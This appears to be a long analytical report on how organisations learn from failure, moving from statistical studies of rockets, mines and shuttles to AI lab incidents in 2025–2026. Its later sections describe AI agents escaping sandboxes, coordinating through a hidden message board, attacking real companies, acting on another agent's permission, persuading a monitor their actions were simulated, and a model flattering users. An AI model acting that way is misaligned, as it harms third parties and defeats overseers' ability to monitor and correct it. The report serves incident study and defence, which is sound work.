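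When Bennett and Snyder added the number of earlier failures to the regression, each failure appeared to lower the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, three times the entire risk. Each success appeared to raise the risk by 0.014 points. Both results were statistically significant. They then generated 1,000 such series and ran the regression on each. They report that false results passed the significance test about half the time, instead of the expected 5%. Longer series did not solve the problem.

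### Testing for learning in liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder then studied real operations, using a database of every liver transplant in the United States. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after. By that definition, 1.09% of the 111,719 transplants between 1989 and 2011 failed.

Bennett and Snyder first ran the standard regression on 41,704 transplants at 99 centres. They used only centres that had started since 1989, so that they could count each centre's failures from the beginning. Each earlier death appeared to lower the next patient's risk by about 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones and averaged the results of 1,000 trials, each earlier death appeared to lower the risk by 0.35 points, about twice as much. The first result is therefore not strong evidence that transplant teams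 learn from their failures.

They propose counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. Leaving out successes removes the forced slope, and the fixed window stops luck from earlier attempts from building up in the total. In tests on simulated data with a window of five attempts, the method showed no learning where there was none, and where they had built some in, it gave the right amount on average.

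For the transplants, they first looked only at the previous operation at the same centre. If the patient in that operation had died within a day, the next patient's risk was 0.74 percentage points higher, or nearly 70% above the average. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made little difference. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true increase could be close to zero or twice as large. Deaths further back, among the ten previous operations, had no clear connection with the next patient's risk.

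This is good evidence that transplant centres did not improve immediately after a death, but weaker evidence about slower learning. A hospital might need months to investigate a death and change its procedures, by which time the death would have fallen outside the ten-operation window. If a centre is short of experienced staff for a few weeks, several patients may die close together, which could hide some learning. The records also do not identify surgeons, so some surgeons may have learned even if their centres did not.

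### Which earlier findings are in doubt

Bennett and Snyder list four well-known studies whose regressions resemble the standard one: Madsen and Desai's study of rockets, Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines, a 2007 study of American railways by Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin, and a 2013 study of heart surgeons by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino.

| Study | How it measured experience | What the faults could do |
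|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai, rockets | Totals of earlier successes and failures | Make past failures look useful |
| Haunschild and Sullivan, airlines | Earlier accidents and the airline's age | Make past accidents look useful |
| Baum and Dahlin, railways | Operating experience and accident experience, on a logarithmic scale | Make past accidents look useful |
| KC, Staats and Gino, heart surgeons | Totals of earlier successes and failures | Push against the result they found |

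The airline study did not count successful flights, but an airline's age is a similar measure because it keeps rising while nothing goes wrong. Bennett and Snyder ran a regression with failures and age on random data and again found false learning. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents. But variety partly depends on that number, since an airline that has had only one accident cannot have had several causes of accidents, so the same problem could also affect their result.

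KC, Staats and Gino found that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The faults in the standard regression make failure look helpful, so they probably did not produce this result.

This does not prove the other three studies wrong. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun them, and each study used additional variables that may have reduced the problem. Madsen and Desai may well be right that launch organisations learn from failure, but their statistics are no longer good evidence of how much they learn. Madsen's study of coal mines is not on the list, but the same doubt would apply if it relied on running totals.

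Strategy Science (2026) gave the paper an award nine years after publishing it. The award committee concluded that, unless researchers apply the suggested remedies, the studies based on observation are more informative than the statistical ones. It added that researchers use similar regressions to study company mergers, alliances and managers' careers.

Bennett and Snyder also suggest that future research could examine whether particular habits help organisations learn. A researcher could test whether companies that write blameless post-mortems, as Google does, improve more after a failure than companies that don't. The result would be more useful to an AI lab than an average across all companies, because the lab can choose its habits.

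### Coal mines after a disaster nearby

Researchers can look for learning without using each mine's own record of failures by checking whether a disaster at one mine changes what happens at others. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines five American mine disasters between 2000 and 2014, each of which killed at least five people. It excludes the five mines where the disasters happened, because physical damage might have affected the results, and studies the other underground mines in the same states.

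The researchers compared each mine's accidents and output before and after the disaster, allowing for permanent differences between mines and for nationwide changes. Because the disaster happened elsewhere, a mine's own failures could not create the false slope. Their regression also included only whether a disaster had happened in a given period, not a running total. They then checked whether accidents had already been unusually low in the two years before each disaster, since that would mean something other than the disaster was probably responsible.

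In the second year after a disaster, accidents that caused no death or permanent disability fell by 17% at the other mines in the state. Deaths appeared to fall by 83%, but the researchers advise caution because the estimates for the years before the disaster were about as low. Output per hour worked fell by 11%.

#### Learning or stricter enforcement

Inspectors don't seem to have caused the change. Inspections, inspection hours, violations and fines did not clearly increase at these mines. The researchers suggest that the federal mine safety agency could not have inspected a whole state more often without a larger budget.

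The mines may have put more people in charge of safety. In the second year after a disaster, the affected state had about 280 more coal-mining managers and supervisors, a rise of more than 40%. These figures cover only four disasters and include surface mines and the mine where the disaster happened, so they are less reliable than the accident figures. But they are consistent with the fall in output per hour, since managers don't produce coal directly.

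Gowrisankaran and colleagues argue that a disaster makes future accidents more expensive for every mine nearby. Public anger is greatest in the state where the miners died, and the next company to have an accident may be more likely to face negligence charges. They also accept that managers and workers may have come to think an accident was more likely. Under either explanation, the mines probably became willing to give up some output to reduce accidents in ways they already knew, rather than discovering anything new about safety.

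The willingness did not last, and the researchers found no significant reduction in any type of accident over the longer term. If learning requires a permanent change in routines, these mines mostly did not learn, though they were more careful for a while. The researchers estimated that the output lost to this extra care cost about 2.7 times the value of the injuries and deaths avoided. The true ratio may be higher, because the benefits include the uncertain fall in deaths.

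#### A death at the mine itself

When a miner died in a smaller accident, enforcement did increase at that mine. Inspections rose by 30% and recorded violations by 33% in the following year. In the second year, less severe accidents fell by 14%, but severe accidents and deaths did not change significantly.

That is hard to reconcile with Madsen's estimate of an 85% fall in fatal accidents. The two studies cover different years, and deaths are so rare that Gowrisankaran and colleagues could have missed a real improvement. But their study is better designed, and it supports only a modest effect. It also shows how easily someone could mistake enforcement for learning, since inspectors visit a mine much more often just after a death.

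### Why lessons fade

Madsen thinks staff turnover explains some of the forgetting in mines, though he did not test this. About 37% of the industry's employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40% of the people who were at a mine when an accident happened would still be there after two years, and 10% after five. This matches the timing of the decline he found. Fast-growing AI labs hire so many new people that the share of staff who remember an incident could shrink even faster than in a mine.

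Organisations can also forget a lesson while most of the people who learned it are still there. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA employed more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures. UT News' *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons* (2016) describes how these lessons faded as meeting deadlines became more important. Managers again began to accept potential problems. In January 2003, a suitcase-sized piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

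The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016) reports that Francisco Polidoro, David Chandler and Pamela Haunschild used the Challenger and Columbia accidents to study why organisations repeat large mistakes. A faulty seal caused the first accident and loose foam caused the second, so learning only to check the seals would not have saved Columbia. A lesson about how managers treat warnings close to a launch date could have helped, but organisations gradually forget that kind of lesson when their schedules are busy.

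This makes the age of a safety rule a poor guide to how strictly staff follow it. They may follow it closely in the months after an accident because they remember why it exists. Later, each successful launch makes the rule look less necessary, even though the rule may be why the launches are succeeding.

### When a lucky escape looks like success

NASA had a warning about the insulating foam shortly before Columbia's last flight. In 2002 a piece of it came off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of the booster rockets. Atlantis completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. After Columbia was lost, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to the outcomes, arguing that the Atlantis damage did not seem to need the same attention because NASA counted that flight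 as a success.

Suppose two managers approve shuttle launches despite the same warning about foam. One shuttle is lost, and the other returns safely only because the foam happens to miss its wing. Both managers took the same risk, but if the agency judges them by results, it will blame the first and praise the second, who may conclude that the warning did not matter.

Escaping disaster once is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a foam strike has a 1% or a 10% chance of destroying a shuttle. If the shuttle survives one strike, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to about 48%. Even after ten strikes without a disaster, it is still about 28%. An organisation that looks only at whether the shuttle came home will notice this weak evidence but ignore the strikes, which prove that foam is coming off the tank.

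An organisation can learn from a near miss only if someone recognises it as one. Madsen and others examined problems that arose in flight during two decades of NASA's unmanned missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* explains that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency paid less attention to safety. Reporting improved when NASA put safety above other goals and when it emphasised the importance of the project. Reported near misses can therefore fall simply because staff have stopped looking for them.

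Researchers have not shown that organisations learn as much from near misses as from accidents. In Madsen's study of mining, minor accidents had only a small, brief effect, and according to strategy+business, Madsen and Desai found that organisations were poor at gaining new knowledge from small failures. Their advice to study near misses is sensible because near misses do little harm, but it rests more on what organisations could learn from them than on evidence that most have done so.

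### What a failure needs in order to teach

An organisation can learn from a failure only if it survives, and new rocket companies often do not. According to The Space Review, their second flights had a 57% chance of failure and their third flights a 33% chance. The Space Review attributes the improvement as much to companies dropping out as to learning by those that remained.

Suppose that five careful companies each fail on 20% of launches and five careless ones on 80%. Half of all their first launches will fail. If every company that fails closes, the survivors will typically be four careful companies and one careless one, and only 32% of their next launches will fail. The industry has become safer even though no company has learned anything. Any study of organisations that failed and carried on can confuse this effect with learning, because it leaves out those that could not carry on.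 The public may still benefit when careless companies disappear, unless their failures do too much damage first.

Failures also have to be common enough to show whether a remedy worked. Rocket builders see failures often. NASA counted 142 in 2,309 orbital launches between 1989 and 2017, or about one in 16. But if an operator with a 1% failure rate makes a change that halves it, there would typically be ten failures in the 1,000 attempts before the change and five in the 1,000 after it. Chance could easily produce that difference even if the change did nothing. Such an operator may wait many years for enough data to tell whether a remedy worked, so it has to judge the remedy by whether it removes the cause of the failure.

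An organisation can fix the cause of a failure only if it knows what the cause was. Investigators do not always find out why a launch failed, even though engineers designed the rocket part by part. In about 20% of the failures that NASA counted, the system responsible was unknown. Developers of AI models have detailed records of what an agent did, which make an incident easier to reconstruct than a rocket explosion. But the model acquired its behaviour through training, so engineers may be able to list every step of an attack and still not know why the model carried it out.

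## What AI labs changed after their own and each other's incidents

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the decisions behind the launch, and enough time has passed to check what it did afterwards.

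### The warning that OpenAI overruled

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and other subjects, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy.

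Some of the expert testers who try out each new model said that this one felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable metrics and launched the model, which it later admitted was "the wrong call".

The A/B test could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved, which favored a model that had learned to flatter. The testers were experienced enough to notice that something was wrong, but they had no metric to support their judgment.

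At first, OpenAI mostly promised to change the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists measures such as better training, new instructions and more guardrails. Days later, OpenAI also changed its launch rules to count behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and users liked the model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known faults.

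OpenAI kept at least its promise about testing. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, includes a section on sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model did almost three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the fixed test has some of the old weakness, and the results from real traffic are more convincing.

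It is less clear that other labs learned from the episode. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 also covers sycophancy, but it was published about three weeks after OpenAI's account, which is very little time to design a new test, and Anthropic's researchers had been publishing on the subject since 2023. The two companies checked each other's models for sycophancy that summer, but by then both had their own reasons to do so.

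### OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a research model that had been getting round the company's restrictions for about two months, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service, although they were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

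On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This also happened to erase the agents' messages. The company fixed the faults it could see but didn't ask why its agents kept looking for them. It then restarted its cyber tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

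The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The next day, OpenAI staff linked the company's agents to the break-in. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they found out when OpenAI asked for the credentials its agents had used to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

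One OpenAI finding useful to any lab that runs similar tests is that agents that couldn't succeed at a task by permitted means kept looking for others, and did so more as they spent more effort on reasoning. The ExploitGym benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

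The second is that OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

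Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, wrote a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The team's observations in May and the repairs of early July fell outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how it handled them.

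### How the warning reached other labs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It checked 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. One model had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

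All three incidents had happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside security lab that worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI and later also tested Astra. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a breach involving OpenAI's models. A warning from OpenAI eight days earlier had apparently led to this notice, through Anthropic and then Irregular. Anthropic's message may not have been the only cause, since Irregular also knew about the Hugging Face break-in by then.

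Google also heard from Irregular at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies during a test in May. Google made sure the companies knew, but didn't tell the public until The Wall Street Journal found out in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because its model had done no damage. Other labs could have learned from the case whether or not it did damage, but by the time it became public they had already found the fault through their own incidents.

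The same article links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, however, OpenAI (2026) stated that the problems in Irregular's tests were separate.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test by Irregular. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Irregular has said it notified the labs concerned in late July. Neither Meta's statement nor Google's mentioned a wider search of the company's own records, so Anthropic is the only one of the three known to have done one.

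| Test and models | When the breach happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face)** | 11–13 July | Staff saw early signs in late May, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| **Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models** | January, and from April | 24 July for three cases, August for a fourth | 30 July, and September for the fourth |
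| **Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models** | Not given | 29 July | 4 August |
| **Irregular's test of Meta's model** | Not given | Probably late July | 5 August |
| **Irregular's tests of Google's model** | May | End of July | September |
| **UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models** | From 25 July | 3 August for OpenAI | 4 August |

The British institute started its test four days after OpenAI's announcement. It gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. In 19 cases, models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models.

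The institute made a mistake in its instructions, but it noticed unusual data transfers on the third day and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest breaches had gone unnoticed for months. The comparison is a strong argument for watching tests while they run.

### One contractor's mistake in four labs' tests

Four labs were affected by the same mistake at Irregular, whose test environments were supposed to be offline but had an internet connection that somebody had left open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". A sandbox is an isolated system in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. The models at Irregular used the open connection, whereas OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their sandbox by exploiting unknown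 flaws.

A second mistake made the first one worse. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, and the invented company's name matched a real company's web address. This happened in the tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, which suggests that all three labs received the same exercise, though none has confirmed it. Irregular normally checks for such matches and blamed "human oversight" for the failure, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

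Meta and Anthropic assigned responsibility differently. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Citing the principle of the blameless post-mortem, it said it would make fixes as if it were solely at fault. Anthropic's approach is more useful because it protects the company if its next contractor makes the same mistake.

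Irregular has promised to keep better records of how it sets up each test, use tools that can follow large volumes of traffic, and warn the companies it works with faster. It also plans to publish advice on running cyber tests securely, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* presents this as a contribution to common industry practice. OpenAI has offered to help write the advice. If the planned standards body adopts it, labs that never hired Irregular could also benefit.

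But Irregular doesn't think every test should be offline. Real attackers use the internet, so a model that can't may appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic allows internet access only for tests that need it, and only if the evaluator and Anthropic can reliably stop a model that goes outside its assignment.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic concluded that its three incidents were closer to failures of the test setup than of alignment. The models had attacked real systems, but they had been told they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they repeatedly described what they found as part of a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real.

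By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had since rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

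Besides the open connection, Anthropic now blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

Google's explanation resembles Anthropic's first one. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not consider the incidents an example of misalignment and emphasised that Gemini stopped in all three cases. That is encouraging, but Anthropic also had a model that stopped, and learned only from reruns how easily the model might have continued. Unless Google has done similar reruns, it can't rule out the same problem.

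The first search of Anthropic's records was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

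Greg Casar (2026), an American congressman, had asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that there were only three breaches. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that the company had not fully answered this and many of his other questions, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic calls its search proactive, and it did act within two days of OpenAI's announcement. But Casar is right about its routine checks, which covered only a sample of most test transcripts after the fact and had missed one incident for about seven months.

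### Monitors, stop rules and new tests

OpenAI now requires its monitor to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra-class models, the rule covers any work with tools. Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. If they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has also made clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

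These rules address what went wrong in May, when a team saw something strange but had no clear instructions about whom to tell or when to stop. With a time limit, staff no longer have to prove an alert is serious before they act. The rule will be hardest to follow if false alarms are common, because each one interrupts expensive work.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of training rewards for models that recognise a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop safely. It uses new exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent hesitated to attack a real company but went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

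Anthropic described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It built a program that monitors tests live. If a model tries to leave the test environment, the program blocks the attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and began using its unreleased models to search those sandboxes for flaws.

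The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep tests offline by default and check this before each one.
- Let the model try to escape under close supervision before the main test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not attack, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains true if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" does not.
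- Monitor the model throughout and stop it if it goes outside its assignment.

The requirement that tasks have solutions matches what OpenAI reported about ExploitGym five days earlier. Anthropic may have learned this from OpenAI, but it had also found in its own training that impossible tasks encourage misconduct.

Some of the work in Anthropic's August account began months before the July incidents, so it can't be a response to them. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, after finding more faults in them than it could fix. It flagged over 10% of the environments as defective. Also in April, it began a company-wide security drive and eventually moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outsiders.

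The tests that Anthropic built from OpenAI's published details are better evidence of learning between labs. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. They then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details, so OpenAI's influence is documented here, unlike in most cases of apparent copying between labs.

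Anthropic has also added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. In one such simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is still high for an action a model should never take. The newer models took these actions only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated, so the rate on real systems may differ.

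Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught its incidents. They caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, where the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This result should worry OpenAI. Such monitors work best when a model openly admits it is breaking the rules, as many of OpenAI's agents did, but they may fail when a model has wrongly concluded that its actions are harmless. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as the model attempts them, caught the behaviour reliably.

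### Pausing training

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training while they made these changes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it tried out its safeguards on smaller ones. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

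OpenAI was also cautious because it was preparing to release Astra, whose cyber abilities would have required stronger controls even if OpenAI's agents had never broken into Hugging Face.

After a pause for repairs, someone has to decide when training is safe enough to resume. OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

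In a safety case for training, a lab might claim that its agents can't reach the internet. It would describe the barriers, its staff's attempts to break them, and the monitoring that would reveal a failure. At OpenAI, one team observed the first unauthorised internet access, and training continued. If OpenAI had needed a safety case in May 2026, that access would have contradicted a claim on which its permission to train depended, and someone would have had to stop the run or defend a revised case.

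A safety case can also become a formality if the people who write it want the run to go ahead. The lab's leaders would face the same pressure as managers who grant exceptions to a safety framework before a deadline. The proposal would offer more protection if someone outside the company could reject the case.

### Promises and evidence

The table lists what each company said it would change, the public evidence that it did so, and whether another lab is known to have made the same change.

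| Incident | Promised change | Evidence of the change | Adoption by another lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's flattery (OpenAI, 2025)** | Test for sycophancy and let bad behaviour block a launch | Sycophancy results in the GPT-5 system card | Anthropic tests for it too, but started earlier |
| **Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI)** | Monitor reasoning during tests and training, with rules for stopping | Training delays and OpenAI's own account | Anthropic searched its records and simulated the incident |
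| **Breaches in Irregular's tests (Anthropic)** | Block escapes live, set rules for outside testers and add new tests | Published test results and an agreement for METR to investigate | None documented |
| **Breaches in outside tests (OpenAI)** | Review how it arranges outside testing | Irregular paused its tests and says it added safeguards | Anthropic set similar rules after its own breaches |
| **Breach in Irregular's test (Meta)** | Investigate and publish the facts | None documented | None documented |
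| **Breaches in Irregular's tests (Google)** | Work with Irregular on its testing | Google's statement | Irregular's repairs may also protect other clients |
| **Internet access in September (OpenAI)** | Block internet access during training of its most capable models | Training stopped until 1 October | Anthropic already blocked outgoing connections by default |

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the promises. METR's investigation of Anthropic should eventually provide a better check. METR has eight weeks, with the option of more, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It can also speak to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms avoid the main weakness of the OpenAI investigation, which excluded the weeks when staff missed the warnings.

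The last column shows how rarely anyone can trace a change at one lab to an incident at another. The clearest example of such a link is Anthropic's search of its records, which took only two days to begin because OpenAI had published the basic facts quickly. For that search, Anthropic needed to know little more than that agents had got out. The companies have been less consistent about sharing how it happened.

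### Whether OpenAI learned enough to prevent another escape

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its lessons from Hugging Face, a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company barred internet access.

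The September incident was much less serious than the one in July, when hundreds of agents worked together and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. But a configuration error caused it, as one had caused the breaches at Irregular, so the danger was already well known. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had publicly recommended checking every test environment's connections. The same check on training runs might have caught OpenAI's error.

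OpenAI also decided that month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that did not reliably stay within its assignment and authority. That is the best sign so far that the company learned something from its incidents. In 2025 it launched a model despite doubts about its behaviour, then promised to let such doubts block future launches. In 2026 it gave up a planned release for that kind of reason. The public record doesn't show whether the 2025 promise led to the decision. OpenAI was also under investigation and heavy public scrutiny, and it may have feared another incident more than a delay.

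The two events are compatible, because leaders can become more willing to cancel a release while engineers still make mistakes in network settings. GPT-6 Astra had passed the test that OpenAI based on the July break-in, but that test measures whether a model attacks systems outside its assignment and doesn't detect a connection that someone has left open.

OpenAI could reply that it now finds more incidents because it searches more thoroughly. It has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases would probably have gone unnoticed a year earlier. If people treat every disclosure as proof that a lab is getting worse, the lab has a reason to stop looking.

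Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall if labs check more of their records. Suppose a lab runs a million tests a year and agents escape from ten of them. If staff check a tenth of the records, they'll typically find one escape. The next year, the lab improves its safeguards and only five agents escape, but staff check every record and find all five. The public hears of five times as many escapes even though agents escape half as often.

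The argument is weaker as a defence of the September incident, because better monitoring can explain why OpenAI noticed the open connection but not why the connection was there a few weeks after the company had strengthened its barriers. To show that agents are escaping less often, a lab could run its current monitor on both old and new transcripts and publish the number of escapes per million runs for each set, along with how long each escape went unnoticed. OpenAI has already used its newer monitors to review a training run that contributed to the July model, and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common as training continued.

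During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one, which protects other companies that use the tool.

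On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. A lab can't count escapes that its monitors don't detect, so the number it reports could fall because agents have become either safer or better at hiding.

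## Reporting systems that carry the lessons of an incident to other companies

Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 because OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but no law had required the announcement. Some governments now make AI developers report certain incidents, and aviation has had a confidential reporting system for half a century. Such systems help other companies only if someone works out what a report means and sends them the lesson.

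### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum warns that people often confuse three activities. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety findings. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
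|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Continuous, whether or not anything has gone wrong | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone discovers the incident |
| **Direction** | Between all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on who can help |
| **Purpose** | To learn together and prevent harm | To let the authority see and supervise what is happening | To stop the harm and repair the systems |
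| **Example** | A lab tells its rivals about a new jailbreak | A developer tells a state agency that its model caused an injury | A lab stops a test and cuts off its agents' internet access |

Suppose a lab tells a regulator that its AI agents escaped from a test through a faulty software server. The regulator might demand repairs or just file the report. A second lab with the same server won't learn about the fault unless the regulator's staff realise that it could affect others, remove the confidential details and send a warning that engineers can use. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) therefore want the government bodies that receive reports to have enough technical skill to draw conclusions from them. They expect building that skill to take governments considerable time and talent.

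### A model of how fast labs could learn

A small model shows how much it matters whether lessons reach other labs. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from data. Suppose there are n labs, and each meets a particular fault at a rate of r times a year. When one lab meets the fault, the lesson reaches any other lab, and that lab adopts it, with probability q. A lab can then learn from its own failures, at rate r, or from those of the n − 1 others, at rate (n − 1)rq. Together these give:

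Rate of learning = r(1 + (n − 1)q)

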